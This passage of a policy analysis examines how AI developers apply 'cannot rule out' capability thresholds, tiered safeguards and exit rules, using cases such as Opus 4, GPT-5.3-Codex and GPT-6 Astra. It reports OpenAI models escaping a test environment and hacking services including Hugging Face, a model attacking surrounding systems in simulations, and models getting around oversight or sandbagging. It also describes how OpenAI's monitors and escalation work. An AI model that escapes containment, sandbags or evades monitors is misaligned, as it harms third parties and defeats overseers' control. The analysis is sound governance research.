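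The size of the trial supports that reading. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for Opus 4's uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6 times, with roughly a 30% chance that the true figure is above the 2.8 cutoff. For Sonnet 4, the range is about 1.2 to 2.5 and the chance is about 0.5%. The calculation depends most on the internet-only group's average score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.9 times, above the cutoff, even if the Opus 4 group had performed the same.

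The other evidence was mixed. Every participant made critical mistakes, and Anthropic regards a written plan as a much weaker test than a real attempt, which takes materials and laboratory skill. But Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The trial also used an early and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, which left a gap in the evidence on that model. However, Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who also questioned the models, judged Sonnet 4 to be about as capable as its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, which had an uplift of 1.53 times in the previous round.

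Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 on the same day, so it did not apply the "cannot rule out" rule to every new model.

The trial was only one reason for the decision. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were required and to start finding their faults. The safeguards were nearly built by the time the results came in, so applying them to Opus 4 took relatively little extra effort. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what an unprepared company would do with the same result.

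Anthropic also had to rule out the next level up, ASL-4, for Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 policy. Anthropic did describe the danger it was testing for, which was substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but it called its work on this preliminary. A company can't convincingly rule out a level it has only sketched, although Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the short computational biology tasks and creative biology questions for that level.

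Few other developers could have applied the rule using comparable evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI had to classify ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. None of the tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) showed that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's High threshold. A version without refusals did better than earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert's 42%. It did no better than its predecessors on virology questions.

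SecureBio found that the agent correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. Two SecureBio virologists questioned it for about ten hours and found that it could combine background, experimental design and practical advice in one answer, which gave a clearer route to harm. Seven other experts thought it would speed up people who already had some laboratory experience, but found that it still made errors that could set such people back by months.

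OpenAI treated the agent as High because earlier models had been "on the cusp" of that level and the company believed that recent gains, though each looked minor by itself, could together take a model over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues later used the same reasoning, that small increases can add up, to argue against judging open models by marginal risk.

Outside reactions were divided, mainly over the safeguards. *Risky Business*, by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for rating the agent High without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, objected that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Safeguards against misuse were easier to see. Fortune (2025) describes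 refusals of suspicious biology requests and systems that flag possibly unsafe ones for expert review.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI applied the rule to the cybersecurity capabilities of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In November 2025, it had judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that its models would cross the threshold soon. A model reaches High if it removes the obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

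OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning more clearly than the biology decisions did. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a cutoff, called a "canary threshold", for each test. A model over the High threshold would have to pass all three tests, so failing any one was a reason to rule High out. Earlier models had failed at least one.

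GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. That didn't prove it was High, because the tests were easier than real attacks. One used challenges with scripted solutions, another covered only web applications, and the simulated networks in the third had no defenders who might notice an intrusion. But OpenAI no longer had a failed test to show that the model was below High, so it treated the model as High.

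The change from the previous model may have been small. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test associated with that skill, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which is well within chance. If the cutoff lay between those scores, chance could have determined which model kept the lighter safeguards. A rule that depends on whether a model passes every test still sets a threshold, and GPT-5.2-Codex would have been just below it.

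A month later, OpenAI extended the same safeguards to a general-use model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026), so the precaution began to affect ordinary users as well as programmers.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, its highest level, in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day and called the evaluations preliminary. It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

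OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards on Critical models during development as well as before release, because a model that can break into well-defended systems could do damage inside the company that is building it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and encryption of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can alert security staff, who can interrupt the work.

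In a separate incident in July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was already tightening security when it got the Astra results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July hack | Paused certain frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements |
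| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's accounts don't fully separate the two causes. On 18 August it named both the hack and the Astra evidence as reasons for slowing down, but *Path to Astra* (2026), from 1 September, ties the two-week pause to the hack alone. The "cannot rule out" finding stopped only some development work, and teams could resume once their work met the requirements.

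During those weeks OpenAI collected better evidence. In the most informative tests, Astra received an initial goal, the source code of a widely used product, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to contribute ideas. Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to go from an ordinary user account to full control, all within 12 hours.

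On 1 September OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Results from Irregular, the outside laboratory, support that conclusion less clearly. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that it solved 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold concerns "many hardened real-world critical systems", while OpenAI describes two such products in its expert tests. The designation was also a judgement, although working exploits supported it.

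### What OpenAI gained in those weeks, and what it paid

If OpenAI had waited until it was ready to call Astra Critical, it would have started the extra protections on 1 September at the earliest. The rule started them 25 days earlier. During that time, staff were running the model with tools and no outside user had access to it, so the benefit was protection against theft of the weights and harmful actions by the model. The rule also gave the public and the government 27 days' notice before the release.

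How much harm this prevented is unknown, and OpenAI reports no theft or escape that the new controls stopped. Some of the controls would have existed anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol. The finding of 7 August extended it to all other use of Astra with tools. Astra's improved behaviour is also hard to credit to the rule. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July hack, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems, while Sol did so in 56% of tests. But OpenAI attributes much of its progress on alignment to research that began well before August.

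The clearest published drawback is the extra computing time. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers, so a workload of a million chip-hours needs about 200,000 more. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards, but it gives no figure and doesn't separate the effects of securing Astra from those of responding to the hack. Before 7 August, OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long it was delayed.

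The safeguards block some of users' legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop even tasks unrelated to security. Defenders build exploits to demonstrate flaws and decide which to repair first, but with its default safeguards Astra completes only 2.4% of these tasks, compared with 92% for organisations admitted to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. Most of this restriction predates Astra, since Sol's default figure was already 5%.

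On these numbers, the burden of the precaution looks small compared with an attack that causes losses in the billions, one of the scenarios OpenAI plans for. The burden was small partly because the doubt about whether the model was over the line lasted less than a month.

### The zone of ambiguity and other people's decisions

In February 2026 Anthropic reviewed how the rule had worked for its own models. It had worked inside the company. In several cases a model had clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it, and Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway. But Anthropic had also hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act when a model crossed a threshold. The "zone of ambiguity" made this harder, because Anthropic's internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

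Anthropic can restrict its own model because it can't show that the model is safe, but a government that wants to restrict everyone's models usually has to show that they are dangerous. Being unable to rule out danger doesn't meet that standard. A competitor may also suspect that Anthropic's claim is marketing. Ambiguity was not the only obstacle, as Anthropic itself says, because the political climate in the United States had also turned against regulation.

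Other companies adopted a weaker form of this precautionary approach. OpenAI adopted High safeguards for biology two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and Anthropic notes that some other companies have added similar classifiers. They acted without proof of danger, probably because the safeguards were affordable.

Astra was a harder test, and the response was mixed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said a week after OpenAI's announcement that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But it links their efforts to actual security incidents at several companies, which are much easier to explain to a legislature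 than the possibility that a model has crossed a threshold.

How long the uncertainty lasts also depends on the domain. In cybersecurity, a working exploit quickly settles whether a model has the capability, and the software's maintainer can confirm it. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a designation in 25 days. In biology, Anthropic was still uncertain nine months after releasing Opus 4, because laboratory trials take much longer. Developers could make a stronger case to outsiders in biology by publishing a probability with their reasons. A government can weigh "about a 30% chance" against the possible losses, but "cannot rule out" could mean 2% or 80%.

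### Precaution without an end date

Rule-out tests stop working once every new model passes them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk have saturated rapidly. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being over the threshold before testing, and any model over it would pass the test. If only 20% of the models below the threshold pass, a pass raises the chance to 68%, and a fail rules the model out. If 95% of the models below the threshold pass, a pass raises the chance only to 31%, and the test rules out hardly any models.

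OpenAI's record in biology suggests that this has happened. OpenAI reused the wording from ChatGPT agent for GPT-5 the following month, and in September 2026, fourteen months after the first decision, it was still treating Astra as High "precautionarily" in biology. By then it had retired two of the three cybersecurity tests that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed in February, because they were saturated.

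A permanent precaution may be justified. Models have become much stronger since July 2025, so they are presumably more likely to be over the High threshold, and a developer that proved its model was over it would apply the same safeguards. The precaution can also be temporary, as when Google eventually ruled out a critical level in biology for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The burden falls mainly on cheap, weak models, which get the same restrictions with much less reason if they pass a saturated test as easily as the strongest models do.

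Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but a rule-out test is only valid if every model over the threshold would pass it. If the new test is too hard, a dangerous model fails and the developer declares it safe. Because safeguards apply by default, a company can't avoid them by skipping its tests, which is one of the rule's main advantages. But it can avoid them by finding a test that its model fails, so the rule gives developers a motive to choose tests that are too hard. An outside reviewer should therefore ask the developer to explain why an attacker would need the tested skill. For its three cyber tests, OpenAI gave an explanation based on past attacks.

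A precautionary decision could also come with a deadline. The developer would name the study that could settle the question and the date it expects results, then explain publicly if it missed that date. In May 2025, Anthropic said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and might go back to ASL-2, but it set no deadline.

### What a designation means

A High rating from OpenAI may mean that a model has the ability, or only that the company can't rule it out. The official wording is usually careful, but the public statements around it are less so. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate attacks. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent is standing by*, described ChatGPT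 agent as the first model the company had "classified" as High. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that Astra had met the Critical threshold, two weeks before OpenAI said so.

Whether a model has been shown to reach High or is only being treated as High hardly matters to its users, since the safeguards are the same. It matters more to people who use the ratings as evidence. A researcher who measures progress by counting High models would include some whose abilities were never demonstrated. A legislator who hears that a model "hit" High, and later learns that nobody had shown it, may discount the next warning. The distinction also affects when a company can relax the safeguards. The company needs evidence that the model lacks the capability, and if it had previously established that the model crossed the threshold, it must also explain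 why the earlier evidence was wrong.

Developers could fix most of this by publishing two ratings, one for how they treat the model and one for what they have shown about it. OpenAI came close to this with Astra. It gave separate dates for its doubt about whether the model was over the line and for the designation, and it published the evidence for each.

### Whether the rule is affordable at higher levels

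So far, companies have mostly applied the rule to safeguards that were practical to put in place. Anthropic describes ASL-3 as feasible with acceptable drawbacks, namely moderate extra computation and some harmless requests blocked. It doubts that this will hold for higher levels. Its example is SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably take help from national security agencies. If a company couldn't rule out that its model had crossed a threshold requiring SL5, it would have to stop under the rule.

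The cost condition from the previous section shows why the same degree of doubt can't trigger every level of safeguards. If safeguards cost one unit and would prevent a loss of 20, a developer should adopt them once the chance that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. If the next level's safeguards cost ten units and the loss is the same, that chance must exceed 50%. The figure stays at 5% if the loss also grows tenfold, which is plausible for thresholds that involve state weapons programmes or novel pathogens. A developer should therefore state how much doubt triggers each level, rather than use "cannot rule out" for all of them.

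Anthropic responded by changing its commitments before it reached those levels. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, and argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave AI development to careless ones. That argument has some force when a competitor is close behind with a similar model. It is weaker when the model that might be over the line is well ahead of everyone else's, because the company would lose little of its lead through a short delay and much more if the model were stolen.

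Astra is the main counterexample to the claim that the rule fails at the highest capability level. OpenAI applied the rule to Astra at that level, Critical, while competing with other companies, and released the model 27 days later. But OpenAI could build the Critical safeguards itself in a few weeks, and it judged for itself that they were sufficient. OpenAI would be in a different position if it could not rule out Critical capability in biology, where it is still developing its list of possible safeguards.

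OpenAI is also changing its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that it began the rewrite as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. OpenAI says it wants the framework to cover training and deployment together, and its actions in August were stricter than before. Still, because OpenAI is revising the rule just as the rule starts to restrict it, outsiders should compare the two versions closely. In particular, they should check whether doubt alone is still enough to trigger the Critical safeguards, or whether OpenAI would first have to be convinced that a model had reached the threshold.

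## Lighter duties for models below the main threshold

A company that can't rule out that its model has crossed the main threshold has to pay for the full safeguards, even if the model later turns out to be harmless. The company could instead increase duties in steps, with a few inexpensive safeguards for models some way below the threshold. Putting a model on the wrong step would then make less difference to the safeguards it gets.

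### When a middle step pays

Suppose the full safeguards cost 10 units and prevent a loss of 100, while a lighter set costs 1 unit and prevents 30% of that loss. The table shows the cost of the safeguards plus the loss the developer should still expect, for three chances that the model is over the threshold.

| Response | 2% chance | 8% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2 | 8 | 20 |
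| Light safeguards | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15 |
| Full safeguards | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The light set is the best choice when the chance is between about 3% and 13%. Without it, the developer would apply no duties when the chance is below 10% and the full set when it is higher. A middle step is worth having only if the share of the loss it prevents is larger than the share of the full cost it incurs. The light set prevents 30% of the loss for 10% of the full cost.

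### Google's tracked levels

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the tracked level if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. It reaches the critical level if such help adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe".

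The other tracked level concerns models that might act against their operators. A model reaches it if it is good enough at working out its own situation and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The definition therefore includes models for which Google is uncertain about the risk.

| Duty | Tracked level | Critical level |
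|---|---|---|
| Tests of how close the model is | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold below the level | No | Yes |
| Assessment of the remaining risk before release | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by an internal governance body | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | No | Yes |
| Recommended security level for the weights | No, but Google must judge security adequate | Yes |
| Aim to tell governments about a material, unmitigated public danger | No | Yes |

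So apart from the safety case, a model at the tracked level goes through most of the same process.

Google can also accept the risk from a model's stealth capabilities without extra safeguards if it considers the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. But a model reaches this level by being good at working out its situation, so its behaviour in tests is especially weak evidence of its inclinations. Google partly accounts for this by repeating the assessment periodically and including high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

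Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, although four of its models in a row set off its cybersecurity alert. Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks, and these repeated alerts suggest that it should add one for cybersecurity next.

### The tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code requires signatories to define at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, but it doesn't require them to create a tier below the main threshold.

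OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and California's law. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In the first two domains, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds. Tier 1 for weapons covers models that offer little more than a search engine does, or that give experts minor help. OpenAI attaches no specific duties to Tier 1. It promises to tailor safeguards to each model's capability, so a model near the top of Tier 1 might get more safeguards, but outsiders can't tell which ones it would get or when.

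Astra seems to have reached the highest of these tiers. OpenAI designated it Critical in cybersecurity, which matches the description of Tier 3, so the company would need a fourth tier to have one above Astra's.

The framework also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, whereas OpenAI's framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could presumably help cause the smaller disasters first, which would justify a lower capability threshold for them, like Google's tracked level for weapons. However, OpenAI uses nearly the same capability thresholds for both.

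### Meta's provisional rating

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three levels: Critical, High, and "moderate or lower". A model is High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. A moderate model has relevant abilities but couldn't substantially contribute to one, and Meta considers it safe to deploy widely without safeguards aimed at catastrophic risks. Meta releases a High model only after safeguards have reduced its risk to the moderate level.

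For two of its three cybersecurity scenarios, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges that have one target and few defences, and gives the model ten tries at each. Meta rates the model moderate or lower if it scores below 75% in every category. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays the planned deployment until it has run harder tests, such as an attack on a defended network of several machines. The ten tries make the first test sensitive, because a model that succeeded on only 13% of its attempts would reach 75% if all the challenges were equally hard.

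This puts a strict but temporary restriction on a model whose status is in doubt. Meta knows which tests will end the restriction and has a commercial reason to run them. The simple challenges still produce near misses, since a model that scores 74% in every category does not have to take the realistic tests. But Meta can set the cutoff for those tests low, because a false alarm leads only to some further testing and a short delay.

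Meta also rates each form of release separately. The same model could be rated Moderate if users reached it through Meta's servers and High if Meta published the weights, because users could then fine-tune it. A developer whose model is close to a threshold can therefore choose a safer way to release it instead of withholding it.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks for developers to fill in. It offers lighter duties to developers whose models score below the cutoffs on a set of general benchmarks and a set of inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, provided the developers have not specially trained those models on chemical or biological data.

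METR's three conditions depend on the models themselves, unlike California's revenue test. While all three hold, the developer tests its most advanced models before release and publishes the scores. Every three to six months, it also gives an outside auditor its results and a forecast of when its models will cross the lines. Once any condition fails, the developer must test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. It then needs a third party to approve a safety case before it trains its leading models further. It must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

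METR deliberately sets the lines low. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols, it wants the line well below both the 79% that human experts score and the 57.4% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored. This catches near misses early, but the comparison scores come from models released in 2024. If developers filled in the blanks with numbers below those scores, most capable models of late 2026 would probably fail the conditions, leaving few developers on the lighter step.

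### OpenAI's removal of Low and Medium

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed the lower two levels from its framework, which had rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company explained in its change log that these levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the two remaining levels "map to specific operational commitments".

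OpenAI lost little protection by dropping the Medium rating, because a Medium rating did not stop a release and most new capable models would have received at least that. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure "more sensible" but considers the framework inadequate overall. Other critics replied that the lower ratings had helped outsiders compare models and see how close each one was to High. The original framework also required safeguards to bring a model's risk down to Medium before release. OpenAI now has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for outsiders to check.

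OpenAI could have attached duties to its Medium level instead of deleting it, though it was right that a level without duties protects nobody. Below High, it still starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, can ask for deeper research before it decides.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It judged Astra under the existing levels in September and still used the High rating for Astra's successor in November. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement that covers research, internal use and external release in turn. If the new version of the framework is organised the same way, duties may depend more on how OpenAI uses a model and less on the model's level. OpenAI did not mention an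 intermediate level when it announced the changes.

OpenAI already has a lighter duty for models below its main threshold, because its new monitoring requirement starts at GPT-5.6 Sol's level of ability, which is below Critical in cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in showed why a duty at that level might help. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using in its products would have prevented the incident, so the model needed an existing protection that OpenAI had reserved for work it considered riskier, rather than a new kind.

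### Measures for a near-miss model

A developer can choose from several measures that cost less than the full safeguards.

| Measure | Benefit for a near-miss model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Limits the damage while evidence comes in | Legitimate users wait |
| Logging and monitoring | Can reveal misuse and abilities that tests missed | About 20% more computation for the monitored work, and interruptions |
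| Stronger weight security | Makes it harder to steal the model and remove its safeguards | Security staff and slower research |
| Notice to government | Gives officials time to test and prepare | Some staff time, and the risk of intervention |
| Delayed release of weights | Lets the developer change its mind | People who run or modify models themselves wait |
| Earlier retesting | Shortens the life of a wrong verdict | Staff and computing time |

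Only the monitoring figure comes from a company's own measurements, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads. A developer can reduce this figure by monitoring only some of a model's work. If a near-miss model uses tools in 30% of its work and the developer monitors only that part, total computation rises by 6%.

OpenAI's monitoring begins with small detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For a model just below the threshold, a developer might run only the detectors and keep logs, so that it could look for past misuse if a later test showed that the model had crossed the threshold.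 Logs are cheap to store, but keeping them intrudes on users' privacy.

OpenAI staged access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, offering them first to a small group of testers. Meta can try a model on a limited percentage of its users after a preliminary assessment. Neither approach reveals much about misuse, because trusted testers don't include attackers and a small sample of users may not either. Staged access mainly gives the developer time to run other tests.

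The cost of securing a model's weights depends on what security a company already has. Google recommends protection for models at its critical levels for misuse that may include background checks, teams that watch for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. A company that already protects its best model this way can cover a near-miss model at little extra cost, but a small developer would have to build these protections from scratch. The strictest controls are a poor fit for a near miss at any company. Meta expects the tightest limits on access to a model's weights to prevent its teams from developing the model further.

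OpenAI planned government tests of Astra while it was still unsure whether the model was Critical. Telling officials about such a model takes little work, but a company may fear how they will respond, especially after the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. Developers would probably report near misses more readily if the law kept the reports confidential and didn't allow a report alone to justify a restriction.

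The case for delay is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't undo the release. It could first offer the model on its own servers for a few months and fine-tune a copy as an attacker would. The delay achieves less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

Retesting could follow METR's template, which calls for repeating the full assessment at least every six months, but with a shorter interval for models just below the threshold. Retesting is probably the easiest measure to justify, because it restricts nobody unless the result changes.

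### More steps, more lines

Each added tier of duties creates another threshold that models can narrowly miss. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly over 100 points, and we can't be sure which side of a threshold a model belongs on if it scores within 5 points of it. One threshold leaves 10% of models in doubt, and three well-spaced thresholds leave 30%. If duties rise from 0 to 10 units in equal steps, a misclassified model's duties are off by 10 units with one threshold and by 3.3 with three. The average error is the same, because three times as many models are in doubt but each error is a third as large.

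Phasing in safeguards over several thresholds therefore helps only if one large error does more harm than three small ones. That is likely when a dangerous model is wrongly placed below a threshold, provided developers introduce the most effective safeguards first. A dangerous model placed just below a single threshold gets no safeguards, whereas one placed just below the highest of three thresholds lacks only the last and least effective group.

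The extra thresholds also create work, because testers need a task and a cutoff for each one and someone has to settle three times as many doubtful cases. Definitions may get harder too, since experts who struggle to define "meaningful" help with a weapon will also have to distinguish it from "minor" help. One middle tier with inexpensive requirements avoids most of the abrupt increase in duties at the main threshold, and a fourth or fifth tier would probably do more to create disputes than to improve protection.

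A middle step can also become an excuse to put off the full safeguards. In the worked example, a developer without a light option introduces the full safeguards at a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, while a developer with a light option waits until about 13%. This delay is reasonable if the light safeguards prevent 30% of the loss. If they prevent only 5%, keeping them at a 12% chance has an expected cost of 12.4 units, compared with 10 for the full safeguards. A company that wants to release a model soon has a reason to overestimate how much its light safeguards can prevent.

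A policy could remove that temptation by keeping the trigger for full safeguards where it would be without the middle step. In the example, a 10% trigger leaves the developer at most 2 units worse off than waiting would, even if the light safeguards work as well as the developer hopes.

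## When a model moves back across the line, or the line moves

A rule for when a developer must start safeguards does not settle when the developer may stop them. A model that reached the threshold last month may score just below it this month, because the test is noisy or the developer has released a new version. The developer can also redefine the threshold, which puts an unchanged model on the other side.

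### Why a single line causes flip-flopping

Suppose a developer switches safeguards on when a model scores 60% or more on a test of 200 tasks, and off when it scores less. It releases a new version every month and tests each one on fresh tasks. The model's true score stays at 59% all year. With a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, each version has a 39% chance of reaching 60%, so two successive versions fall on opposite sides of the threshold 47% of the time. Over twelve releases, the developer would switch the safeguards about five times on average.

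Measurement error helps attackers, who need only one version without safeguards. If the threshold is 60 and twelve versions of a model each have a true score of 61, all twelve should have safeguards, but the chance that at least one scores below 60 is over 99%.

A new model can score lower than its predecessor. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose research problems that the company has already solved. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a newer internal model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so these results changed nothing. But if safeguards had depended on a cutoff of 52%, they would have applied to Mythos Preview and the newer internal model but not to Mythos 5.

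### A rule with two lines

A hysteresis rule makes it harder to leave a regulated category than to enter it. Similarly, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't keep switching it on and off around 20. For a model, safeguards might start at a score of 60 and end only after three consecutive scores below 50.

| True score | Chance that one result is 60 or more | Chance that one result is below 50 | Chance of three in a row below 50 |
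|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Under 0.1% | 92% | 78% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 50% | 13% |
| 55 | 8% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 59 | 39% | 0.5% | Practically zero |

The gap is ten points because chance alone seldom produces a drop that large. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points, so a ten-point drop is two standard errors.

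The three results have to come from different tasks, because a model that does badly on one set will do badly on it again. The rule should also limit how often the developer may try. A model with a true score of 50 has a 13% chance of exiting on its first three tests, but a 58% chance of getting three low results in a row at some point in twelve tests. Repeating the tests doesn't correct for weak elicitation or sandbagging, so at least one of the exit tests should follow fine-tuning on correct examples.

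The rule can treat two models with the same score differently, which is justified because earlier scores are also evidence of a model's ability. A model that scored 62 last month and 57 now keeps its safeguards, while a new model that scores 57 gets none. If the first model's ability hasn't changed, its average is 59.5 and it has a 42% chance of being at 60 or above. For the new model, the chance is about 20%. That may still be too high to leave the new model unguarded, and a hysteresis rule does nothing about it, so a model that has never reached the line needs a safety buffer.

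The more serious drawback is that false alarms are hard to reverse. A model with a true score of 55 has an 8% chance of reaching 60 by luck, and after that it will almost never get three results below 50. Developers need another way to correct the error, such as a test with 2,000 tasks, which would cut the standard error to about 1.1 points.

### How other laws handle exits

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, which means they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 33, the Commission ends the designation only if the platform stays below that same figure for an uninterrupted year, and the extra duties stop four months after it notifies the company. A platform that drops to 44 million for ten months and then returns to 45 million has to start the year again. In May 2025 the Commission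 used this rule to end the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site whose user numbers had stayed below the threshold for a year.

US bank regulators use four quarters of data to decide both when a bank becomes subject to stricter standards and when it stops being subject to them. Under the rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019, a bank enters the lowest of four tiers of stricter standards when its assets average $100 billion or more over four quarters. To leave, it must have less than $100 billion in each of four successive quarters. A bank already in the tier with assets of $97, $98, $99 and $101 billion would stay there because of the one quarter above $100 billion, even though its average is below $99 billion.

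Article 52(5) of the AI Act lets the provider of a model that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk request a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission has to take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A slightly lower benchmark score would probably not count as a new reason. A general advance in the field might, because the Act measures models against the most advanced ones, so a model could lose its designation without changing.

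A model that is in the EU class because of its training compute can't drop out of it, since its total training compute never falls. Revenue can fall, so a developer can move back and forth across California's revenue threshold. A frontier developer with revenues of $510 million, $490 million and $505 million in successive years would need a safety framework, then not need one, then need one again.

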